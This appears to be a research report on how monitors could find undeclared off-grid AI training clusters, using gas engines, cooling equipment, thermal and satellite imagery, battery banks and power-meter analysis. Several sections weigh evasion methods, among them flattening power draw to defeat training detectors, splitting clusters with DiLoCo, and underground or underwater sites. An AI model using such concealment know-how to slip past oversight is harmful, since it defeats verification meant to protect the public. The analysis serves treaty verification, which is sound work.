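| Nitrogen oxides per year | 180 tons | 640 tons | 3 tons |

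Turbines are probably the easiest to recognize because each has a large stack and air intake that few other machines have, although seven would take up much less room than 572 fuel cells. Gas engines in containers would look much like the diesel backup generators at an ordinary data center. This could conceal that the site is off-grid, but it would not make the building look less like a data center, because rows of backup generators are one of the features Epoch looks for. Engines are harder to interpret at an oilfield or inside their own hall.

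Fuel cells need the most units and have no flame, so an analyst would probably see a large area of similar cabinets without tall stacks. An area that size is easy to spot in a photograph from above, but the analyst could mistake it for a battery installation.

Heat can resolve some of these doubts, because it shows which machines are running. Backup diesels are cold most of the time, while a cluster's main engines are hot day and night. SELC's flight identified running machines this way at Colossus 1. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes how journalists used a thermal drone in January 2026 to show turbines running without permits at Southaven. On-site generation also adds a lot of heat. A cluster that draws 170 MW from the grid releases about 170 MW of heat, mostly through its cooling equipment. If it runs on its own engines, the total is about 425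 MW.

SELC and the journalists took their thermal images from aircraft, which a hostile government could keep out of its airspace. Satellite images are getting closer to the same level of detail. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A trailer-mounted turbine would be at least four pixels long in its images, so an analyst could probably tell that a row of turbines was hot but might struggle to tell small engines apart. The Federation suggests thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

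Exhaust gas is a weaker clue. Satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide, which forms in the exhaust of engines and turbines, but instruments such as the one on Europe's Sentinel-5P have pixels several kilometers wide, so they work best for large sources far from other pollution. The plaintiffs calculate that the Southaven turbines could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A satellite might detect them if they ran near full output, although traffic and industry around Memphis would blur the signal. At 180 tons a year, the engine plant in the table would be much harder to separate from its surroundings, and the fuel cells' 3 tons would almost certainly be undetectable.

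### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Once Epoch AI has identified a data center, it uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers need. Its model takes the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of each unit, and predicts how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch then calculates:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
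- Total power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the whole site's maximum power to the computers' maximum power. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

The method has worked well in the few cases where Epoch could check it. At one building on Google's Omaha campus, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. In other cases, Epoch's estimates were between 77% and 118% of a figure from another source. But Epoch tuned the method on some of the same data, and it expects one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

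Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are a different problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

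A power estimate that is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is usually good enough for equipment monitoring. A monitor who sees cooling for 130 MW of computers and no substation could look for roughly 40 engines and ask who sold them.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

Epoch usually knows where to look before it buys an image. It learns of data centers from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images and permits to confirm the details. Even when it discovers a site by satellite, it tends to start with a lead. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

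In September 2026, Epoch's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The remaining sites may be missing without being hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most that opened before 2024. But if public research has located only about half of a mostly unconcealed industry, a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Epoch warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The plant for 10,000 H100s is below that size, and the plant for 100,000 is above it.

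An automated search might do better. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, found every site above 10 MW in its test sample, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites, and the possible miss rate depends heavily on it. If Clymer tested 10 large data centers and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 sites, it could be no higher than about 3%. A test sample also contains only known data centers, which are probably more conspicuous than the ones a monitor would be looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find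 smaller sites.

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit in that range. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small with a row of cooling towers would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The owner of 1,000 H100s would more likely use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

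The owner of a 10 MW cluster could avoid cooling towers too, by using air-cooled chillers as OpenAI's much larger Abilene campus does. If each chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, 10,000 H100s would need about a dozen, more than most hospitals have but not extraordinary in an industrial area. With chips four years newer, the same work might take less than 3 MW, including cooling, and Clymer's program found no data centers that small.

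False alarms matter as much as misses when the search covers a whole country. If a country has a million buildings large enough to hold a cluster, a program that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms, and even a 0.1% rate would produce 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the false alarm rate of Clymer's program. The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than they are. It thinks even very large data centers may not be feasible to find without already knowing their locations, because the buildings can look too generic. This judgment is about a human analyst using ordinary photographs, so it does not directly contradict Clymer's result. Neither source describes a successful search of an entire country.

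Cost is another obstacle for anyone without their own satellites. The Federation puts commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering the roughly 8 million square kilometers of the contiguous United States once would cost at least $120 million. A single survey could also be out of date within weeks, since Southaven's turbine count doubled in less than seven. Free images can show newly cleared land every few days, but their 10-meter pixels are too coarse to show fans or exhaust stacks. They would not help with a converted warehouse, which may not require clearing any land.

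A monitor with a list of places to check would have much less area to search. If it got 500 addresses from gas records, permits or generator orders, high-resolution images of one square kilometer around each would cost a total of $7,500 at the lowest price. New images taken on request might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Analysts could examine every image by hand.

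## What batteries hide and what they reveal

Satellite images of off-grid AI plants often show long rows of battery containers beside the generators. Developers install them mainly to absorb the rapid swings in a training cluster's power demand.

### Why training makes demand swing

A training run consists of many short steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before starting the next step. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds.

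Because the chips pause together, the drops add up. If 100,000 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, paused at once, demand would fall by about 56 MW, a third of the whole site's demand. Real swings are often smaller, because software can do some of the calculation during the communication. Elon Musk said in an August 2024 interview that power demand at Colossus shifted by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to the Texas grid operator. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3.1 model.

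In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and other engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia analyzed the power readings of a large training job. Most of the swing in power demand occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Demand also changes less regularly, when the cluster saves a copy of the model or recovers from a failure.

### Why generators cannot keep up

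A generator's output has to match demand at every moment. When demand drops, the shaft speeds up and the frequency of the current rises until a controller cuts the fuel. At Colossus, demand could jump back up before the controller had finished adjusting. An off-grid plant has only its own machines to absorb such a disturbance, which the public grid would spread across thousands of spinning machines. Tesla found that generator controls were too slow to follow an AI load accurately, and that the swings displaced the generator's bearings.

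Swings can also damage a turbine's shaft, which twists slightly under load and vibrates strongly at certain frequencies. Choukse and colleagues put those frequencies at about 7 to more than 100 cycles per second, well above the main frequency of training's power swings. But Tesla also reports a faster component, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, which overlaps with that range. Neighboring generators can start to oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 cycles per second. Holbrook and colleagues say that oscillations like those at Colossus shorten a shaft's working life.

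Swings in demand can also increase pollution. Holbrook and colleagues explain that modern low-emission turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated output, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that level, emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide jump, which could put the plant over its permit limits.

### How storage absorbs the swings

A battery charges when the chips pause and discharges when they resume, so the generators can run at close to the average load. This takes very little energy. To level a 20 MW swing, a battery has to absorb 10 MW and then supply 10 MW. Even if each phase lasts half a second, only about 1.4 kilowatt-hours go in and out. A Megapack, Tesla's container-sized battery, stores nearly 4,000 kilowatt-hours. But it can absorb or supply only about 1.9 MW, so power is the limit, and leveling the swing would take at least six Megapacks.

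Tesla says its batteries remove more than 70% of the variability. Removing nearly all of it is harder, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls controlling batteries for this purpose an open challenge.

Flywheels can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds, according to Pandey and colleagues, and supercapacitors run out even sooner. Batteries can also cover an outage of an hour or more, which helps explain why developers often choose them.

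An owner can also smooth the load without storage by making the chips do useless calculations while they wait. Meta's engineers did this with a setting named "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* estimates that the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt-scale site. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in version of this that keeps their power from falling below a chosen floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chips' rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.

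### The batteries at Colossus and Bowling Green

xAI's first phase of batteries at Colossus was 150 MW, far more than a 20 MW swing requires. The extra capacity has other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes the Megapacks as backup for outages and periods of high demand.

Battery containers are easier to count than to rate for power. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks at Colossus 1 in May 2025, with 324 MW of capacity, but counted only 119 in images from May 2026 and estimated their capacity at about 120 MW. This works out to 1.9 MW per container in the 2025 entry and about 1 MW in the 2026 one. At the higher rating, 119 containers could supply about 230 MW.

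Meta's data center near Bowling Green, Ohio, will have a much larger battery bank relative to its generators. The pipeline company Williams is building an off-grid plant there with 350 MW of gas turbines and engines. Cleanview's *Meta Bowling Green (Apollo)* lists 176 Megapacks, which together can supply 339 MW and store 678 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant* (2026) gives a very different figure, about 120 MW of batteries. New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project* reports that Williams filed an amended application the month after the state's approval, so the battery bank may have grown since then.

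A similar discrepancy exists at a second Williams plant, in Licking County. The regulator approved the plant with 116 MW of batteries, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026), but the developer's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* gives 339 MW. A monitor who relied only on approvals could underestimate a plant's batteries by a factor of almost three.

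### Why batteries cannot replace generators

When fully charged, the 678 MWh battery bank at Bowling Green could carry a 339 MW load for two hours. It could run 100,000 H100s, which draw about 170 MW with cooling, for four hours. Running them for a day would take about 4,080 MWh, or 1,060 Megapacks, and the owner would then need another source of electricity to recharge the batteries.

Trucking in charged batteries would not work either. Each day, even a cluster of 10,000 H100s would drain about 106 Megapacks, whereas about ten trailers of compressed gas could supply it.

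Batteries do let a plant keep its spare generators switched off. If a turbine fails and its replacement takes ten minutes to start, batteries can carry the load in the meantime. For a 170 MW load, eight Megapacks would store enough energy, but it would take about 90 to deliver the power. The owner still has to buy the spare turbine, so batteries hardly reduce the generator order that a monitor would look for.

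### Running a cluster on solar power

Solar panels could recharge the batteries without a gas supply. Researchers at LUT University in Finland modeled an off-grid system that supplies a constant 1 GW in a Nordic climate from wind, solar, batteries and a backup source. The system needed about seven times as much wind and solar capacity as the load, according to pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds* (2026). At that ratio, a site drawing 100 MW, enough for about 59,000 H100s with cooling, would need about 700 MW of wind and solar capacity.

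Solar alone would not work in a Nordic winter, so the estimate below applies the ratio to a sunnier place. If panels there average a quarter of their rated output, 400 MW of them would generate as much energy as the load uses in a year, but with nothing to spare for battery losses or cloudy weeks. Installing 700 MW would leave a margin of 75%.

The land estimate uses the Oak Run project in Ohio, where 800 MW of solar panels would cover about 4,400 acres, according to Court News Ohio's *Solar Energy Farm Must Present More Visual Impact Information to Receive Approval*. That is 5.5 acres per megawatt. Oak Run plans to grow crops and graze animals between the panels, so a site without farming might fit into less space. Tesla's figure for batteries is 400 MWh per acre.

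| Off-grid solar site with a 100 MW load | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 400 MW | 700 MW |
| Land for panels | 2,200 acres | 3,850 acres |
| Battery storage | 1,600 MWh (16 hours) | 4,000 MWh (40 hours) |
| Megapacks | about 415 | about 1,040 |
| Land for batteries | 4 acres | 10 acres |

The lower battery estimate covers one long night, and the higher one adds a completely overcast day. A small working site suggests the higher estimate is realistic. In Sparks, Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a data center on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. At the same ratio, 700 MW of panels would be paired with about 3,700 MWh of batteries. Holbrook and colleagues report that the Nevada site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, but it has a grid connection as backup, which an off-grid cluster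 would lack.

A solar-powered cluster would leave no record with a gas company and would need no combustion permit, unless its owner added backup engines. But it would need far more land than a gas-powered one. Williams' 250 MW gas plant in Licking County occupies 109 acres, or about 44 acres per 100 MW. By the higher estimate, a solar-powered cluster would need nearly 90 times as much land per 100 MW. Its panels would cover almost 16 square kilometers, or about 156,000 pixels in a free satellite image with 10-meter pixels.

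Solar farms are common, so finding one would not be enough to identify an AI cluster. An analyst would have to notice that it had no transmission line and stood near a building with a lot of cooling equipment. But the owner would have to buy or lease the land, and might need planning approval. A few dozen gas engines are probably a better choice for an owner trying to avoid attention.

### What smoothing removes from power readings

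Training draws power in a steady rhythm, which could help a monitor tell what a cluster is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users). Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times. Their program searches for a pulse of about one cycle per second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

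In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so the hourly readings many utilities use for billing would be too infrequent.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an operator could probably disguise sudden power changes with only a small loss of performance. Kimpson and colleagues found that disguising the regular pulse is harder. Of the eight ways they tested of altering the training schedule, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program often. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. That version also needed 93% more computing to train a small model to the same standard.

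An operator could hide the pulse without slowing the training by putting a battery between the chips and the meter to flatten the load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they propose either putting the meter between the battery and the chips or measuring the current flowing in and out of the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Both remedies become harder if the storage is inside the racks, and the industry is moving in that direction for ordinary engineering reasons. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for it. NVIDIA already builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, which it says can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%. To bypass this storage, a monitor would need sensors much closer to the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026)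 used one such sensor, a probe measuring a single H200 chip, to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

These methods suit a site that a monitor can already enter. They could expose forbidden training at a declared data center, or help inspectors check a claim that a building holds a cryptocurrency mine. They would not find an undeclared off-grid cluster, because no monitor would have a meter there.

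Smoothing also leaves total energy use almost unchanged. Batteries waste a little electricity in every cycle, and dummy calculations waste more, so the plant burns slightly more gas. A gas company's records would still show high, flat consumption.

### Battery purchases in a crowded market

Battery orders are a poor way to find a cluster because many other customers buy the same product. Utilities store solar power for the evening, developers trade electricity on the grid, and factories keep batteries for outages. At Tesla's factory in Texas, the orders for two Megapack installations would look almost identical to a monitor, although one provides 130 MW of backup for a data center and the other provides 125 MW to the Texas grid.

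SemiAnalysis describes Tesla as the market leader. Tesla deployed 31.4 GWh of storage in 2024, and its output has grown since. Its competitors include the Chinese companies CATL, BYD and Sungrow.

Liberty Energy's data-center clients have battery power averaging 50% of their gas capacity, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At that ratio, the 186 MW plant for 100,000 H100s would need 49 Megapacks, which store about 190 MWh, or 0.6% of Tesla's 2024 deployments. The engines for the same plant would take 5% of INNIO's 2025 capacity. The solar-powered site is easier to notice because its 4,000 MWh of batteries equals almost 13% of Tesla's 2024 total, though its owner could split the order among several makers.

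A monitor would learn more by combining battery and engine records. An order for 50 Megapacks is unremarkable, but 50 Megapacks and 42 gas engines going to the same address suggest an off-grid plant with a demanding load. Tesla's cooperation might be unreliable in some cases, because Musk also runs xAI, which spent $430 million on Megapacks in 2025.

### Battery banks as a clue from above

Satellite images show the same combination. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* reports 45 battery containers at each of Meta's twin plants, Socrates South and Socrates North. Epoch AI noted batteries and ten turbines at Socrates South in an image from March 12, 2026. Williams planned to finish the plant in the third quarter, so the equipment was visible at least three months earlier.

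A large battery bank beside gas generators does not prove that a site is an AI cluster. Power companies also put batteries at gas plants that serve the grid, and some mines and oilfields have quickly changing loads that batteries can smooth. The batteries are stronger evidence of an AI cluster if the site has no transmission line and a nearby building has enough cooling for tens of megawatts of computers.

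Batteries reveal least about small clusters. At Liberty's ratio, the plant for 10,000 H100s would need only five Megapacks, which could pass for shipping containers from above. An owner could also leave out the battery bank by using racks with built-in storage or by running dummy calculations. If the simulated 10.5% is a rough guide, dummy calculations would raise the gas needed for 100,000 H100s from 34 million to about 37.6 million cubic feet a day.

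## A government that wants to hide a cluster

Nearly all the evidence about small generators comes from American companies that apply for permits, announce contracts and get sued by their neighbors. A government that builds a cluster in secret may control the permit office, the newspapers, the gas network and some of the engine makers. The American record is therefore a fair guide to what a monitor could learn about a private violator, but a monitor could learn less about a state.

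### What a state can suppress

| Source of evidence | Effect of state control | What a foreign monitor still has |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits and generator registers | Disappears | Nothing |
| Gas company records | Disappears | Images of new pipelines |
| Sales by the state's own manufacturers | Disappears | Perhaps delays in exports |
| Press, lawsuits and neighbors | Mostly disappears | Scattered posts online |
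| Photographs from aircraft | Mostly disappears | Views from outside the border |
| Imported machines and parts | Weakens | Records of foreign sellers, banks and shippers |
| Workers and officials | Weakens | Leaks, defectors and spies |
| Satellite images | Remains, though the state can disguise a site | Construction, cooling equipment and heat |

Several of these sources would fail together if a government were hiding the cluster. Wasil and colleagues compare a set of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods fail for different reasons. A private owner who skips an air permit still has an account with a gas company, but a government can withhold both permit and gas records with one order.

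Democratic governments can pose this problem too. The US government has already called xAI's data center critical to national security and tried to end the lawsuit over its turbines.

A state with its own engine industry, such as China, can also buy engines from domestic manufacturers. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, unexplained delays in Chinese exports of generators and transformers would mean that China was diverting them to its own data centers. Such delays would be a poor test for a single hidden cluster, because delivery times have grown for ordinary commercial reasons and 42 engines, enough to power 100,000 H100s, would hardly affect them.

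States that have to import their machines find it harder to hide a cluster. *Signals in the Noise*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative study of nuclear smuggling, found that buyers who use front companies and forged documents evade detection too often. But these buyers still rely on ordinary trade, banking and shipping, which leave traces in public data. A government cannot erase the records that other countries hold.

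Satellite imagery is the main source of evidence that a state cannot switch off. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has about 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, Epoch's cooling model, company disclosures and data on the chips. So outsiders can measure a large site inside China, at least when its owner is not hiding it and publishes some information. But Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's data are Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

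### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most explicit estimate of how large a site monitors could miss. They expect monitors to be able to find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners make no effort to hide them. But they think monitors cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site in that range would have a power plant of five to 42 gas engines.

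The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from the cooling plant, which reveals a site of that size but looks ordinary at a smaller one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the 1 MW load is similar to a large hospital's or a cold-storage warehouse's. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave less paperwork.

The satellite evidence for that figure comes from the single test of Clymer's image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one study can show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

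There is less evidence for the range that applies to hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective against one of 10,000. These ratings are judgments, not test results, and Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the subjects they did not investigate enough. They say it is very uncertain what an owner could achieve, but they think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult. Saying that monitors "cannot rule out" a hidden site therefore means only that they could not be sure there is none, not that an attempt to hide one would probably succeed.

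Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip production to estimate the most chips a hidden cluster could contain. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for as the upper limit.

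This limit is too loose to help much. A million H100s would draw 1.3 GW before cooling, ten times as much as the largest site in the uncertain range. The limit may not hold for a state at all, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. A government could move chips from a company whose ownership is well documented, and those chips would still count as traced.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal obstacles and disputes over sovereignty. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after one caught the other. When a government is hiding the cluster, those questions could matter as much as image quality.

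### Secret power plants and hidden buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite naval reactors as evidence that covert power generation on a substantial scale "may be possible". At least 100 US naval reactors exist, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 130 MW, which is within that range. They think that secretly setting up hundreds of megawatts of generation for a cluster split among several sites would take real effort but seems feasible for a state.

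Naval reactors show that a compact plant of the right size can run without a grid connection or gas deliveries, but nobody has shown that a state could install one beside a data center unnoticed. Few countries have such reactors, and rival navies already watch the shipyards that handle them. The site would also have to get rid of the heat from both the reactor and the computers. Most governments would find gas engines or their own grid much easier.

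A state would also have to hide the building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, compared three ways a state might hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they expect to draw 150 to 200 MW. They consider an underwater site possible but unlikely. Satellites would probably not detect its heat, because currents would spread the warm water until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables required. The electricity would probably also come from shore, so putting the computers under water would not hide the power plant.

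Maintenance is the biggest obstacle under water, and it matters on land too. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day. Many common faults require a technician to clean or reconnect a cable, so a cluster needs staff on site throughout a training run.

Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would prefer an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary factory. Both are easier to maintain, and their construction attracts less attention than a fleet of cable ships, though they may be easier to find once they are running. Gas engines are poorly suited to an underground site because they need a constant supply of air, produce exhaust, and would add their own waste heat to that of the computers. A cable from the grid would supply the same power without the exhaust, the extra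 heat or the need for air.

### Splitting one cluster among several sites

A government could also avoid building a large site by spreading the chips over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and suppose that this might make training 30% more expensive. The table applies the earlier calculation, with 4.5 MW engines, to their example.

| | One site | 20 sites | 26 sites, if training takes 30% more computing |
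|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at each site | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Power for the computers at each site | 130 MW | 6.5 MW | 6.5 MW |
| Engines at each site | 42 | 3 | 3 |
| Engines in total | 42 | 60 | 78 |

Each small site would have three engines, which could just as well belong to a hospital or a food factory, and its computers would draw less than 10 MW, the level above which satellite detection has worked. But splitting the cluster raises the total number of engines by 43%, because each site needs its own spare capacity, and by 86% if training also takes 30% more computing. This would leave more engines to find for a monitor who could connect the purchases.

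The split would work only if the links between sites could carry the training traffic. Exchanging results after every training step requires extremely fast connections, but a family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated changes, which a central program combines into an update for every copy.

In Google's latest version, the sites also do not have to wait for each other. The central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a breakdown at one site does not stop the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on eight separate groups of chips. The results were about as good as with ordinary training, with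 roughly a hundredth of the network traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run that used the same method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

These models are small. No published DiLoCo run has trained a model close to the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Rahman (2026) built a simulator for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to estimate what would happen at larger scales. Rahman assumes that each site has no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, and that training can take about two years.

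According to the simulator, 101 such sites with $91 million of hardware could match the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but only about a quarter of their raw computing would be useful. This is mainly because copies of the model drift apart when many sites train them separately. The owner would also have to train a smaller model than is ideal because each site has little memory, so the result would be worse than GPT-4. With 16 sites and links of 1 gigabit per second, the simulated loss from splitting is only 18%, so training would take about 23% more computing. This is roughly consistent with Scher and Thiergart's guess of 30% for 20 sites, although their sites are far larger.

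Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Rahman is confident that split training can exceed the limits in existing laws and proposals, but much less sure of the exact costs, especially for the largest runs.

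In the most extreme version of this plan, each site has only sixteen H100s and doesn't need its own generator. The chips draw about 27 kW with cooling, which an ordinary commercial grid connection can supply. On-site engines matter for larger sites, where thousands of chips need several megawatts.

The owner would also have to staff every site. Rahman points out that buying, installing and repairing equipment in many places takes more people than running one large data center, and that any of those people could report the cluster. Inspectors who found one site might learn from its network connections and staff where the others were. But losing one site would not stop the training, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

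*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several ways to respond to split training. One is to limit memory at unmonitored sites. Another is to lower the size limit for those sites, which would make monitoring more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, though a competent operator might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could look for the sites.

### What spies and workers might reveal

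Intelligence agencies have sharper satellite images than the public does, and they can intercept communications and recruit people inside a project. A limit based on open research could therefore be too pessimistic, though nobody outside the agencies can say by how much.

The history of nuclear inspections is mixed. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspections that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. But every weapons program involved was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. That outcome is encouraging, but detection may be too slow for AI. Nuclear programs usually take years, whereas Meta's run covered 54 days in the published record, so a monitor who took two years to find an AI cluster might be too late.

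Even the most secret projects can leak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies in the American atomic bomb program, most of them motivated by ideology, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and uranium enrichment methods. The program needed scarce experts and could not be selective in hiring. A hidden AI project might face the same problem. But the spies gave their information to the Soviet government, not to the public or inspectors, so a leak helps a monitor only if it reaches somebody willing to share it.

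The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would try to make that more likely. Governments would encourage people to report hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, and inspectors could interview researchers, cooling technicians and equipment sellers. Interviewing mechanics who service gas engines would also make sense.

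Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as high against private violators but low against states, because a program run by one country cannot easily reach people who work for another. The American securities program that Rahman suggests as a model pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. A foreign government is unlikely to pay a penalty, so the rewards would need another source of funding. Informants would also need a safe way out of the country.

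Inspections can help if an agreement allows them. Rahman gives short-notice inspections a medium rating against both states and private violators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do, because a state could put undeclared chips inside a site where everyone expects to see a power plant and cooling. Refusing an inspection is some evidence of hiding, though a state may also refuse because it wants to protect ordinary military secrets.

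### A hidden site still needs chips

Chips limit a state more than generators do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

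That would make it hard for China to build a secret cluster as large as the leading American ones, but it would not prevent one of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Horinger site alone has 81,000. 100,000 H100s would be about 9% of the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten list for China. Inspectors should notice a gap that size if they counted China's declared chips accurately at the start of an agreement, but they might not without a reliable count.

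A shortage of efficient chips would also make the site larger. Horinger's figures work out at about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.3 kW for an actual H100. At 2.1 kW each, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 300 MW of generating capacity, which would take 67 engines instead of 42. The site would also need more cooling equipment, which would be visible in satellite images.

### How much small generators change the odds

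Small generators would probably do little to help a large state hide a cluster. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that 30 GW is about 2.5% of the average load on China's grid, which implies an average load of about 1,200 GW. A site drawing 170 MW would add 0.014%, far too little to show up in national statistics. A hostile government would not open its utility's records to a foreign monitor anyway, so it would not need to take the site off-grid to keep the monitor from finding it in those records.

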